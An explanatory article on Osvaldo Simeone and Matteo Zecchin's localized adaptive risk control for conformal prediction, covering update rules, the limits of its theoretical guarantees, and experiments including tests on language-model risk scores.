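# Osvaldo Simeone's work on online and localized risk control for sequential decisions

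## Prediction sets, adaptive risk control and the long-run guarantee

Conformal calibration is a family of statistical methods that give a trained model's output a known error rate without changing the model. These methods expand the model's single answer into a set of plausible answers and use a comparison with past outcomes to decide how large the set should be. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began the underlying theory, conformal prediction, in the late 1990s. It works with any model, but a bad model tends to produce sets too large to be of much use.

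Osvaldo Simeone and Matteo Zecchin, who also work on wireless communications, wrote their 2024 papers on the subject at King's College London. Northeastern University London's *Osvaldo Simeone* page now lists Simeone as Professor of Information Engineering and co-director of the Intelligent Networked Systems Institute. The *ZECCHIN Matteo* page of EURECOM, a French research school, lists Zecchin as an assistant professor there.

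Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025) explain most clearly what they want calibration for in *Conformal Calibration*, a survey for network engineers. They consider mobile operators who run AI applications from outside vendors as black boxes. Operators usually install an application and trust that its training data resembled today's traffic. The authors propose adding a calibration layer around each application for its whole working life. Before deployment, the operator calibrates on held-out data, which covers what the authors call nominal conditions. During deployment, the operator keeps adjusting as results come in, because conditions drift. Afterwards, related tools help estimate how a different application would have performed. The authors conclude that "errors are bounded by design", but this is true only of average errors.

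### Scores, thresholds and sets

Suppose a phone app names a mushroom from a photograph x, where each species is a candidate answer y. The model gives 55% to chanterelle, 30% to false chanterelle, 10% to the poisonous jack-o'-lantern and 5% to a fourth species. A score s(x,y), between 0 and a maximum Smax, is higher when the answer fits worse. If the score is one minus the model's probability, the four scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, and Smax is 1. The prediction set contains every species whose score is at most a threshold τ. At τ = 0.75 the app shows two species. At τ = 0.92 it also shows the jack-o'-lantern, which makes the set safer but less informative.

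The loss L is the harm from one prediction set, on a scale from 0 to a ceiling B. In the simplest version L is 1 when the true species is missing from the set (a miss) and 0 when it is there (a hit). Graded losses work too: for a model that outlines tumours on medical images, L can be the fraction of tumour pixels that the outline leaves out. The risk is the average loss, and the target level α is the risk the user is willing to accept. One condition runs through everything below: enlarging a set must never increase its loss. (Readers who go to the papers will find the threshold under the letters λ, q and θ. In *Conformal Calibration* it is a cut-off on the model's confidence, so there a lower threshold gives a larger set.)

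### One threshold from held-out data

The offline way to choose τ is conformal risk control (CRC), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced as a generalization of conformal prediction. The user sets aside n cases with known answers and computes the loss on each at every candidate threshold. CRC then picks the smallest τ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses at τ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

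With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the left side is at most 0.1 when the calibration losses sum to at most 9. For the mushroom app, that means at most nine misses in 99 photographs. This is slightly stricter than 10% because the extra B counts the next, unseen case at the worst possible loss. The correction matters most when data are scarce. With eight calibration cases, B alone contributes 1/9, or about 0.11, which exceeds α, so no threshold qualifies and the method uses the largest one available.

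In return, the expected loss on the next case is at most α. The proof uses a second threshold, τ′, the smallest at which the average loss over the 99 cases and the future case is at most α. Nobody can compute τ′ in advance, but it is never larger than τ, because τ was chosen using the largest possible loss for the hundredth case. Since a larger threshold never increases the loss, the loss at τ is at most the loss at τ′. The last step requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The future case is then equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at τ′ is the average over the 100, which is at most α.

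Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. With that spread, many individual splits had a loss above 0.1. The theorem allows this. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines the expectation over the draw of both the calibration data and the test case, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a risk above the target.

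The last step of the proof fails under distribution shift. If a developer calibrates the mushroom app on autumn photographs from one country and people in another country use it in spring, the new photograph is no longer a random member of the hundred. It may well be among the hardest, in which case the average over the hundred is not a reliable estimate for it.

### Adjusting the threshold from feedback

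Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, gave up on choosing the cut-off once. Their rule nudges it after every outcome, toward larger sets after a miss and smaller ones after a hit. (Strictly, they adjust the quantile level from which the cut-off follows; later papers adjust the cut-off directly.) Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the rule from hits and misses to general bounded losses. Zecchin and Simeone, in *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, their 2024 conference paper, call the result adaptive risk control, or ARC:

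τ(t+1) = τ(t) + η(L(t) − α).

Here t counts the cases and η is the step size. With the hit-or-miss loss, α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, a miss raises τ by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and a hit lowers it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the threshold holds steady only when one case in ten is a miss. The rule uses only the loss, so a user can run it knowing whether each set contained the right answer, even without knowing what that answer was.

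Gibbs and Candès tested their version on share-price volatility, with a 90% coverage target. Although they refitted the forecasting model and updated its calibration data on a rolling window of 1,250 trading days, the coverage of the fixed-level intervals strayed far from 90% for long stretches. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, these intervals failed to cover the volatility of the 2008 financial crisis. The coverage of the adaptive intervals, averaged over two-year windows, stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in their main figure from twelve because the fixed method visibly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

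### Why the average loss converges

The guarantee for ARC follows from adding up its own updates. Over T cases the threshold moves by η times the total excess of loss over target, and dividing by ηT gives

average loss − α = (τ(T+1) − τ(1)) / (ηT).

So the average loss can differ from α only in proportion to how far the threshold has travelled, and the threshold cannot travel far. Once τ reaches Smax, the set contains every possible answer, the loss is zero and the next update lowers τ. Once τ falls below zero, the set is empty, the loss is B and the next update raises τ. A single step overshoots the top by at most η(B − α) and the bottom by at most ηα. If τ starts between 0 and Smax, it therefore stays in a range of width Smax + ηB, and

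|average loss − α| ≤ (Smax + ηB) / (ηT).

For the mushroom app with η = 0.05, the right side of the bound is 0.21 after 100 photographs, 0.021 after 1,000 and 0.0021 after 10,000. The bound is almost useless after 100 photographs because it allows any miss rate from zero to 31%. After 1,000, it limits the miss rate to between 7.9% and 12.1%.

The argument uses no probability, so the data may drift, jump or come from an adversary who has seen the algorithm. It does need a safe extreme. Feldman and colleagues state this condition as a loss below target for the full set and above target for the empty one. In *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same update to a robot's actions instead of prediction sets. They point out that the condition is much easier to meet with prediction sets, because a predictor can always output every answer, while a robot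 moving through a crowd may have no action that is certain to be safe.

Many implementations shrink the steps over time, for instance as η1/√t, where η1 is the first step. Summing the updates still works: each excess loss equals a change in the threshold divided by that moment's step size, and the total comes to at most the width of the range divided by the smallest step. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, proved this for the hit-or-miss loss. For losses up to B and steps η1/√t the bound becomes

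|average loss − α| ≤ (Smax + η1B) / (η1√T).

Zecchin and Simeone print the bound without η1 in the denominator, which cannot be right in general. As η1 approaches zero, the threshold hardly moves from its starting value, even if that value is bad, yet the printed bound gets tighter. The two versions agree at η1 = 1, but at η1 = 0.1 the correct bound is ten times the printed one.

### What an average of 10% permits

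A method can meet its average error target over a sequence and still fail often under some conditions. Suppose 90% of the mushroom photographs are taken in daylight and the app misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are taken with a flash and the app misses 55%. The overall error rate is 0.045 + 0.055 = 0.10, which is on target, but the app is wrong more often than right for anyone who forages at dusk. Feldman and colleagues found the same problem in a model that estimates distances from road images. They calibrated its intervals to cover 80% of the pixels on average, and the intervals met that target, but coverage in the central patch of the image fell below 60% in 17% of the frames. Adding a second target for the centre reduced that figure to 9.9%, but it also widened the intervals and raised overall coverage to about 85.6%.

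Misses can also cluster in time. With η = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.5, the mushroom app can miss twelve times in a row before τ passes 1 and the set includes everything. Twelve misses in 1,000 cases barely change the average. Smaller steps allow longer runs. With steps of 1/√t, the same threshold after 10,000 cases allows a run of 56. Feldman and colleagues measured such runs with a counter that goes up by one at each consecutive miss and returns to zero at a hit. A predictor that knew the true distribution would average α/(1 − α) on this counter, or 1/9 at a 10% target. On five real series, covering electricity use, appliance energy, road traffic, wind power and power prices, the calibrated intervals reached their 90% coverage but still averaged above 1/9 on the counter, so their misses came in streaks. Using the counter as the loss in the update brought its average to the target and kept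 coverage valid.

An app can meet the guarantee without any model by listing every species nine times out of ten and none the tenth time, so that it misses exactly 10% of the time. ARC can behave in a similar way. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates proved that with a constant step, a fixed score function and a rational α, the threshold infinitely often reaches values that cover nothing and values that cover everything. This happens even when the data are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If the steps instead shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite, i.i.d. data bring the threshold to the correct value, provided that value is unique. Steps of η1/√t just miss the second requirement, but steps that shrink slightly faster, such as those proportional to t to the power −0.6, meet both. Smaller steps make the threshold slower to react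 when the data distribution changes. The three researchers therefore suggest resetting to a larger step after a suspected shift, and they show that the long-run guarantee still holds if resets are rare enough and the steps do not shrink too fast.

### The limit on guarantees for single inputs

One would naturally want a stronger guarantee, that the miss rate is at most α at each input and not just on average over all inputs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, argue for it with the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could still be wrong for every patient under 25. Statisticians call the success rate over all inputs marginal coverage and the success rate at a single input conditional coverage.

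Without assumptions about the distribution, a method can guarantee exact conditional coverage only by producing uninformative sets. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, building on earlier work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved this for inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly, as is normal with continuous measurements. If a method guarantees a miss rate of at most α at almost every input, for every possible distribution, then its sets for a numerical answer are infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. For a choice among labels, each label must appear in the set with at least that probability. At α = 0.1, a mushroom identification app that covers 100 species would have to list at least 90 of them on average. This is because no finite sample contains the exact input in question, so the data cannot rule out that the answer behaves differently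 there.

Guaranteeing coverage only for groups of inputs does not help much. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee of 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get it is to require 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the misses fell within one tenth of the population, the miss rate there would be only 5%. The resulting intervals are very wide, and the paper's main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better.

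Guarantees cannot hold for every subgroup because subgroups can be arbitrarily complex. They are feasible for a restricted collection of groups, or for averages that weight the inputs smoothly toward one region. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes the weighted version as only a partial way around the impossibility. Zecchin and Simeone use weighted averages in the online setting, with a threshold that depends on the input.

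## The localized threshold and what is proved about it

Localized adaptive risk control (L-ARC) replaces the single cut-off τ with a threshold function g(x) = f(x) + c. The constant c is the same for every input and serves the same purpose as τ in ARC. The function f raises or lowers the cut-off in particular regions of the input space. An answer y enters the set for input x when its score s(x,y) is at most g(x).

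### One update

Both parts start at zero. After a case with input X and loss L, Zecchin and Simeone update them as follows:

c ← c + η(L − α)

f(·) ← (1 − λη) f(·) + η(L − α) k(X,·).

The first line is the ARC rule. The second shrinks the current f by the factor 1 − λη and then adds a bump centred on the latest input, upward if the loss was above target and downward if it was below. The kernel k sets the shape of the bump. In most of the experiments, k is κ exp(−d²/ℓ), where d is the distance between two inputs, or between features computed from them.

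Suppose the mushroom app misses, with α = 0.1, η = 0.1, κ = 1 and ℓ = 1. Then c rises by η(L − α) = 0.09, which raises the threshold everywhere by that amount. At the photograph itself, the bump adds another 0.09, for a total rise of 0.18. At distance 1, the kernel is 0.37 and the total rise is about 0.12. Far away, the rise is 0.09. A hit has the opposite effect, at a ninth of the size. If flash photographs lie close together and far from daylight ones, misses on flash photographs add bumps in their region while hits in daylight lower c, so the flash threshold ends up above the daylight one.

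With λ = 0.0001, the default in the experiments, this step shrinks f by only one part in 100,000. But the shrinkage stops f from growing without limit, and both of the paper's theorems depend on it.

### Reweighting the inputs

No method can guarantee the target risk at every input without giving uninformative sets, so L-ARC needs a weaker definition of local reliability. It comes from Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*. They start from an equivalence: coverage is correct at every input exactly when the coverage error averages to zero under every possible weighting of the inputs. Demanding this for all weightings is hopeless, but one can demand it for a chosen class. For a non-negative weight w, the weighted risk is

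E[w(X) L] / E[w(X)].

In the earlier mushroom example, the app missed 5% of daylight photographs and 55% of flash photographs, which made up a tenth of the total. A constant weight gives the marginal risk, 10%. Counting each flash photograph three times gives (0.045 + 0.165)/1.2, or 17.5%. Counting only flash photographs gives their conditional risk, 55%. The class of weights therefore determines whether the risk considered is marginal, conditional, or somewhere in between. The weighted risk is also the ordinary risk in a different population, where heavily weighted inputs are more common but the relation between input and answer is the same.

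Gibbs and colleagues obtain coverage guarantees from finite offline data for a finite list of groups, which may overlap. With 999 calibration cases and five groups that each contain 20% of the population, their non-randomized method covers between 90% and 92.5% of each group at a 90% target. Exact coverage is not achievable for the much richer classes that kernels generate, so they estimate the remaining error. L-ARC uses one of these richer classes. Its weights are non-negative functions w = f_w + c_w, where f_w is a combination of kernel bumps and c_w is a constant. A smaller length scale ℓ makes the bumps narrower and the requirement more local.

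### The localized guarantee

Theorem 1 assumes i.i.d. data and steps that shrink as η1/√t. It applies to the average of all the threshold functions used up to time T, so it describes a user who calibrates for a long time and then freezes the averaged threshold. As T grows, the weighted risk of that threshold is in the limit at most

α + κB‖f_w‖ / E[w(X)].

The norm ‖f_w‖ measures how large and how uneven the bump part of the weight is. For a single bump k(·,μ) centred on a point μ, the norm equals √κ.

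With κ = B = 1, if w is a single bump, its norm is 1 and E[w(X)] is at most 1, so the bound allows a gap of at least 1 above α. Since the loss never exceeds 1, the bound adds no information. A milder weight, such as 1 + 0.1k(·,μ), has a norm of 0.1 and a mean of at least 1, so the gap is at most 0.1. At α = 0.1, the weighted risk is therefore at most 0.2.

That second bound is informative, but it is no evidence of localization. The weight lies between 1 and 1.1, so any method with an overall risk of 0.1 has a weighted risk of at most 0.11. The same reasoning applies to every weight in the class. If the overall risk is exactly α, the constant part of w contributes nothing to the weighted excess. The bump part never exceeds √κ‖f_w‖ in size, so it contributes at most √κB‖f_w‖. For κ of 1 or more, then, a single threshold with the right overall risk already meets the bound in Theorem 1. (For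 κ below 1 the printed factor κ should be √κ, which is what the norm bound in the proof supports.)

A much better result sits inside the proof, as equation 41. The averaged threshold approaches a function g* = f* + c* at which the expected update is zero. For c, this means that the overall risk is exactly α. For f, it means that new bumps and shrinkage cancel at every point μ:

E[(L − α) k(X,μ)] = λ f*(μ).

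Dividing by the average kernel weight gives the risk under a bump centred on μ:

α + λ f*(μ) / E[k(X,μ)].

Suppose μ is a typical flash photograph, the average kernel weight around it is 0.1, and f* raises the threshold there by 0.3. With λ = 0.0001 the excess is 0.0003, so the weighted miss rate is 10.03%. The theorem is less precise because its proof replaces f* with the largest function the update could produce, whose size is proportional to 1/λ, so the λ in front cancels. The exact formula also shows that the miss rate stays slightly above target in regions where f* is positive, which tend to be the hard ones.

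One can bound the size of f* without knowing the data. The update descends an objective that adds a penalty, λ‖f‖²/2, to a calibration cost. Both terms are zero when the threshold is zero. Raising the threshold from 0 to Smax lowers the calibration cost by at most (B − α)Smax. If a full set has loss at most α and an empty set has loss at least α, moving the threshold outside that range never lowers the cost further. The penalty at the minimum is therefore at most (B − α)Smax. With B = Smax = κ = 1, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the excess under a bump is at most 0.0134 divided by the average kernel weight, or 0.134 for the flash photographs. This bound is a calculation from the paper's objective, and Zecchin and Simeone do not state it. It is far looser than 0.0003, but it holds for every distribution to which the equation applies, and it shrinks in proportion to √λ.

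A smaller λ loosens the proof's bound on how fast the average approaches g*, because the bound contains 1/λ². With λ = 0.0001 and the other constants at 1, the bound allows the objective to be about 1.8 billion/√T above its minimum. The exact formula describes a limit, and the proof does not show that a realistic run gets near that limit.

### The assumptions behind it

Theorem 1 requires a non-negative kernel that depends only on distance, has a maximum of κ, does not change too steeply and approaches zero as distance grows. The scores and the loss must meet the same conditions as for ARC. These requirements are mild, but the theorem also has two more demanding ones.

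The first assumption is that the expected loss at every input falls strictly as the threshold rises, for every threshold function in the family. This is impossible with bounded scores, because once the threshold passes Smax, the set contains every answer and raising the threshold further changes nothing. When the answers are labels, the assumption also fails at lower thresholds. For example, the mushroom app shows the same two species at a threshold of 0.75 as at 0.85. So no loss satisfies all the assumptions as written. However, the proof needs this one only to show that the objective has a single minimum and curves upward around it. The penalty already provides that curvature for f. For c, it should be enough that raising the threshold near g* lowers the expected loss on a reasonable fraction of inputs, which is plausible in most applications.

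The second condition is that the loss must be left-continuous in the threshold, meaning its value just below any threshold is close to its value at that threshold. The hit-or-miss loss violates this because it equals 1 until the threshold reaches the true answer's score and drops to 0 exactly there. Again, a weaker condition would be enough. If the true answer's score has zero probability of equaling the threshold, the jumps average out and the expected loss is continuous at g*. Both problems look fixable, but the theorem as printed does not cover the loss that most users will start with.

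### The long-run guarantee

Theorem 2 drops the i.i.d. assumption. For any sequence of inputs of bounded size, with the same shrinking steps, it bounds the distance between the average loss and α by κB plus a term of order 1/√T. Only the 1/√T term vanishes as T grows. At the default κ = 1, with a loss between 0 and 1, κB is 1. The average loss and α both lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules out nothing, however long the run. Setting κ = 0 removes the κB term, but it also removes f and turns L-ARC back into ARC.

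The leftover arises because Zecchin and Simeone sum the changes in the whole threshold, f and c together, and so have to account for the shrinkage of f at every step. The shrinkage per unit of step size can be as large as λ times κB/λ, which is κB. But c does not shrink, and its changes alone are enough to track the losses. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses only the update rule.

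First, f never exceeds κB/λ in size. If it is within that limit before an update, shrinking brings it to at most (1 − λη)κB/λ, and the new bump adds at most ηκB, which restores the limit exactly. (This needs λη to be at most 1, which the method already requires.)

Second, c stays bounded for the same reason as τ in ARC. When c is above Smax + κB/λ, the set is full whatever f is, and when c is below −κB/λ, the set is empty, so in either case the next update does not move c further out. Allowing for one overshoot at each end, c stays in a range of width Smax + 2κB/λ + η1B.

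Third, summing the changes in c as for ARC with shrinking steps gives

|average loss − α| ≤ (Smax + 2κB/λ + η1B) / (η1√T).

This leaves no remainder, and the inputs need not be bounded. But the second step assumes that a full set has loss at most α and an empty set has loss at least α. The proof of Theorem 2 uses the same condition without listing it among the assumptions. The condition can fail, for example, when a tumour-outlining model receives a run of healthy scans and the loss counts each as zero. Even an empty outline then has a loss below α, so the threshold keeps falling and is far too low when the first scans with tumours arrive.

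With λ = 0.0001 and Smax = κ = B = η1 = 1, the bound is 20,002/√T. It falls to 0.01 after about 4 trillion steps, while the ARC bound does so after 40,000. The bound is looser than necessary. Since the kernel is never negative and L − α lies between −α and B − α, f stays between −κα/λ and κ(B − α)/λ. Using this range halves the dominant term and reduces the number of steps to about 1 trillion, which is still too many to be useful in practice.

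The long wait comes from a worst case in which f reaches thousands, although a change of 1 is enough to turn an empty set into a full one. If a user records f at the inputs seen so far and finds that it has stayed between −1 and 1, the same argument gives a bound of 4/√T, which falls to 0.01 after 160,000 steps. This bound depends on the values observed in a particular run, so it isn't guaranteed in advance.

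### Sharper published bounds

For the hit-or-miss loss, the bound without a leftover follows from a theorem that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates had already proved, which allows the score function to change arbitrarily from step to step. Comparing s(x,y) with f(x) + c is the same as comparing s(x,y) − f(x) with c, so L-ARC is ordinary ARC with s(x,y) − f(x) as the score, which changes as f is updated. Shifting this score to make it non-negative and inserting its range into the theorem gives the same bound of 20,002/√T.

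Constant steps give a faster rate. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, study one-dimensional updates that are pushed back whenever they move beyond a fixed distance from zero. They prove that the average push then goes to zero at rate 1/T. For c, the average push is the average of L − α, and with η = 1 their bound is about 10,002/T, which guarantees an average within 0.01 of zero after about 1 million steps. But constant steps produce unstable thresholds even on i.i.d. data. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes this trade-off more generally. Algorithms can guarantee long-run deviations of order 1/√T on adversarial data and still match offline conformal prediction at each moment when the data are i.i.d., but demanding tighter long-run control can make coverage oscillate.

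*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses a different design that avoids the dependence on f. It weights past cases by their similarity to the current one and adjusts online the quantile level used to set the threshold. A level beyond either extreme forces a full or an empty set whatever the weights are, so the long-run bound does not depend on them. At α = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the bound is 91/T, which falls to 0.01 after 9,100 steps. L-ARC could do the same by outputting every answer whenever c exceeds Smax and none whenever c is negative. Its long-run bound would then be the same as ARC's, although Theorem 1 would need a new proof for the altered rule.

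*ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar separation offline. It estimates how risk varies with the input, then calibrates a single number with CRC. Bad estimates make the sets less well adapted to each input but cannot invalidate the guarantee on overall average risk.

### Which data each guarantee covers

The long-run guarantee, like ARC's, holds under distribution shift, but it allows most of the misses to fall on flash photographs because c records only the total. The localized guarantee limits the risk around flash photographs, but it assumes that every calibration case comes from one unchanging distribution. The reweighting allows for later changes in how common each kind of photograph is, but not in how hard a given photograph is to identify.

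So neither theorem guarantees local control while the data drift. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies this stronger goal for groups of inputs, where coverage should hold within each group over the sequence as well as overall.

The update of f does give L-ARC a conditional version. Summing that update at a point μ, as was done for c, shows that the average of (L − α)k(X,μ) over the run differs from zero by at most 2F/(η1√T) + λF, where F is the largest size that f has reached at μ. If F = 1, η1 = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.0021 after a million steps, for any data. Where the average kernel weight is 0.1, the local risk over the run is then within 0.021 of the target. But the only limit on F known in advance is κB/λ, and with that value the λF term is again the leftover κB.

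## How localized control performed in experiments

The bounds on L-ARC are too loose to predict its behaviour over a few thousand cases, so the practical argument for it rests on experiments. Zecchin and Simeone ran four experiments, each comparing L-ARC with ARC on the same model and data. In all four, both methods brought the average loss over the calibration sequence close to the target, but they differed in which inputs the errors fell on.

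### Four comparisons with ARC

The first task was to outline tumours in medical images from five public repositories. Zecchin and Simeone set aside 50 images from each repository for testing and calibrated on the remaining 2,098, with a target of missing 10% of tumour pixels. The kernel compared images by five features from inside the segmentation model, so L-ARC did not use the repository labels. Under ARC, the share of missed pixels ranged from 8% on the CVC-300 repository to 32% on ETIS-LaribPolypDB. L-ARC evened out the five rates by drawing larger outlines on the hardest repository and keeping them about the same size where ARC already did well.

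ARC's overall miss rate in this test was also above 10%, but that is weak evidence against it. The repositories differ in size, so they contributed unequal shares of the calibration images, but they contributed equal shares of the test images. With equal shares, a miss rate of 32% on ETIS-LaribPolypDB and 8% or more on each of the other four sources gives an average of at least 12.8%. If ETIS-LaribPolypDB made up 8% of the calibration images and every other source had a miss rate of 8%, the same threshold would give an average just under 10% on the calibration images. ARC could therefore have met its target on the calibration images and missed it on the test images. L-ARC's overall rate was closer to 10%, as expected when the sources have similar rates, because the average then hardly depends on the mix of sources.

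The second task used Elec2, a drifting dataset of 45,312 readings of electricity demand in New South Wales, with a target miss rate of 10%. The forecast was the average demand from 24 to 48 hours earlier. Saturday forecasts therefore relied on demand from Thursday and Friday, which likely helps explain why ARC missed more often at weekends. L-ARC lowered the weekend miss rate, and weekday and weekend rates became more balanced as the length scale fell from 2 to 0.5. Its kernel compared average demand on each of the previous seven days. These averages did not include the day of the week, but the position of the quieter days probably revealed it. Test readings alternated with calibration readings, so the experiment tested how balanced the miss rates were within the calibration period, but not whether that balance would last into the following year.

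The third task came from wireless engineering. A base station can send its signal in one of 11 directions, or beams, and trying more of them takes longer. Zecchin and Simeone simulated a district with buildings and calibrated on 25,000 user positions. The loss is the fraction of the best available signal quality that the station gives up by trying only the beams in the set. They compared L-ARC with ARC and with a version that runs one ARC for positions near the transmitter and another for positions far away. All three met the target, but L-ARC used smaller sets and gave more even signal quality across the district. The two-region version is a fairly weak baseline, though, because L-ARC's threshold produced larger sets around clusters of buildings, and a split by distance cannot match that pattern. A split by obstruction would have been a harder test.

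In the fourth task, a model sorted images into 130 kinds of fruit, vegetables and nuts, with a target miss rate of 25% and 8,000 calibration images. The kernel compared only the model's confidence, the probability of its top answer. ARC missed far too often when confidence was low. With a small length scale, L-ARC stayed near the target at all confidence levels by giving larger sets to the uncertain images. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so at ℓ = 1 the kernel value for any two images is at least 0.37, and every update affects all images substantially. At ℓ = 0.25, the minimum is about 0.02.

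These results all show an effect in the same direction, but they provide less evidence about whether a user needs a kernel to get it. The tumour experiment did not test running a separate ARC for each image source, which a hospital could do if it knows where its images come from. L-ARC is more attractive when nobody knows the relevant groups in advance or some groups are too small to calibrate alone.

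### An independent test on shifting data

Opoku and Banahene compared L-ARC with PromptShift-CRC on synthetic streams and on outputs from small language models. Each response has a risk score, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and a miss is a score above the current threshold. They counted misses in the first 150 cases after each known change in the data (50 for TruthfulQA, a shorter stream).

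A method can keep this count low by always holding its threshold high. To account for that, Opoku and Banahene ran an ARC-type rule with five lengths of calibration history. Each length gives one point on a curve of post-shift miss rate against average threshold. A method's gap is its post-shift miss rate minus the curve's value at the same average threshold, so a positive gap means the method misses more often than the ARC-type rule at that threshold.

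| Data | L-ARC gap, percentage points (± standard error) | PromptShift-CRC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, mean of five streams | +2.77 ± 0.05 | −0.17 |
| MMLU, by category | +0.01 ± 0.10 | −0.07 |
| MMLU, by subject | −0.02 ± 0.04 | −0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −0.04 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | −0.33 ± 0.33 | −0.10 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.64 ± 0.28 | −0.03 |

With its default settings, L-ARC had overall coverage of 0.896–0.899 on the synthetic streams, just below the 90% target, but the gap ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 points. The mean gap of 2.77 points amounts to about four extra misses in the 150 cases after each change. When the first step, η1, was 0.1 instead of 1, coverage fell to 0.84–0.87 and the gap grew to 17–24 points. The steps shrink as η1/√t, so after 1,000 cases a miss raises the constant c by about 0.028 with the default and by only 0.003 with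 the smaller first step.

L-ARC's weakness here seems to come mostly from the type of update it shares with ARC, rather than from the kernel. Both methods move the threshold directly, whereas the rule that produced the curve recalculates its threshold from recent scores at every step. Quantile tracking, the method in the test most similar to plain ARC, also moves the threshold directly. Its post-shift miss rate on the synthetic streams was 13.8%, compared with about 11.4% for L-ARC at nearly the same average threshold.

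L-ARC matched the curve on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Most other methods did too, because the threshold they needed varied little. At a 10% target, the threshold must be near the 90th percentile of the risk scores. That percentile was between 0.955 and 0.980 in all four MMLU categories and 1.000 on TruthfulQA. Even a threshold fixed after the initial calibration had a post-shift miss rate of 9.7% on the MMLU categories.

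RealToxicityPrompts is a more informative test, in which a model continues 4,000 prompts and a classifier scores the toxicity of each continuation. With GPT-2, the 90th percentile of the score was 0.004 for the least toxic quarter of prompts and 0.583 for the most toxic, so the right threshold does vary with the prompt. On average, L-ARC was slightly better than the curve with GPT-2, by no more than one standard error, and worse with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Both averages include prompt orderings in which L-ARC's average threshold lay outside the curve's range, so they don't compare the methods at equal sharpness. In the orderings inside the range, L-ARC beat the curve with both models, by 1.1 points with GPT-2 (16 of 24 orderings) and 0.8 points with Qwen2.5-0.5B (6 of 24). The Qwen2.5-0.5B difference is less than two standard errors from zero.

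Opoku and Banahene have their own method, PromptShift-CRC, to promote, but they chose L-ARC's main settings before running it, published all four configurations and concluded that PromptShift-CRC has no consistent advantage over the curve either. The setup is a bigger concern, because the largest model has only 1.5 billion parameters and L-ARC ran on standard sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of each prompt's meaning) without rescaling and with only two length scales. With PromptShift-CRC's default kernel width, those embeddings hardly separate toxic prompts from others. A past prompt from the most toxic quarter received only 1.03 times the weight of one from another quarter. A kernel a quarter as wide did localize in a variant of PromptShift-CRC that weights past prompts by the kernel alone. It cut the effective number of prompts behind each threshold from 727 to 67 with GPT-2, but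 it brought no consistent gain over the curve. Opoku and Banahene did not try L-ARC with a kernel that narrow. Their test gives reason to doubt L-ARC's defaults on generic embeddings, but it does not show how L-ARC would perform with a kernel chosen for the task.

### Evenness and recovery

The tumour experiment measures whether a finished threshold function works equally well for five groups, while the prompt experiment measures how many errors occur just after the data change. In *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, Lai and Raskutti (2026) simulated these two problems separately, and their results show that a method can solve one but not the other.

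Lai and Raskutti ran two simulations, neither of which tested L-ARC. In the first, the noise in a series grows with its current value. The Gibbs–Candès rule covered 90.0% of outcomes overall, but its intervals had almost the same width everywhere, so it missed too often where the noise was high. In the second, the relation between successive values changes sign halfway through. The Gibbs–Candès rule again covered 90.0%, while a localized method without online adjustment covered only 87.9%. Lai and Raskutti's method, which combines localization with online adjustment, covered about 90% in both simulations.

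L-ARC also has both ingredients, but its default settings suit stable data better. The steps keep shrinking, and old bumps hardly fade. With λ = 0.0001 and steps of 1/√t, regularization removes less than 1% of the first bump over 1,000 cases. If an upgrade to the mushroom app's camera made flash photographs easy to identify, the bumps that had raised their threshold would remain until enough hits offset them, and each hit has only a ninth of the effect of a miss. Until then, users would get longer lists of species than they need.

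### Storage, kernels and feedback

L-ARC stores every past input with a coefficient and compares each new input with all of them. By the end of the beam experiment, one decision required about 25,000 kernel evaluations, and the run had used about 312 million in total. That is feasible on an ordinary computer, but the amount of computation per decision keeps growing as long as the system runs.

Zecchin and Simeone therefore tried a truncated version that keeps only the most recent inputs. On the tumour images, 1,500 stored points worked almost as well as the full method, but that is 71% of the calibration data. With 500 points, the results were close to ARC's but still more even. In the beam experiment, 500 points gave more even signal quality than ARC. Zecchin and Simeone leave the statistical guarantees of such versions to future work.

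Truncation also conflicts with shrinking steps, a problem they do not discuss. The truncated f is a sum of recent bumps, each with a height proportional to the step size when it was added. With 500 stored points, α = 0.1 and the other constants at 1, f cannot exceed about 0.45 after a million cases or 0.045 after 100 million, so the truncated method slowly turns back into ARC. Constant steps would prevent this but make the threshold less stable.

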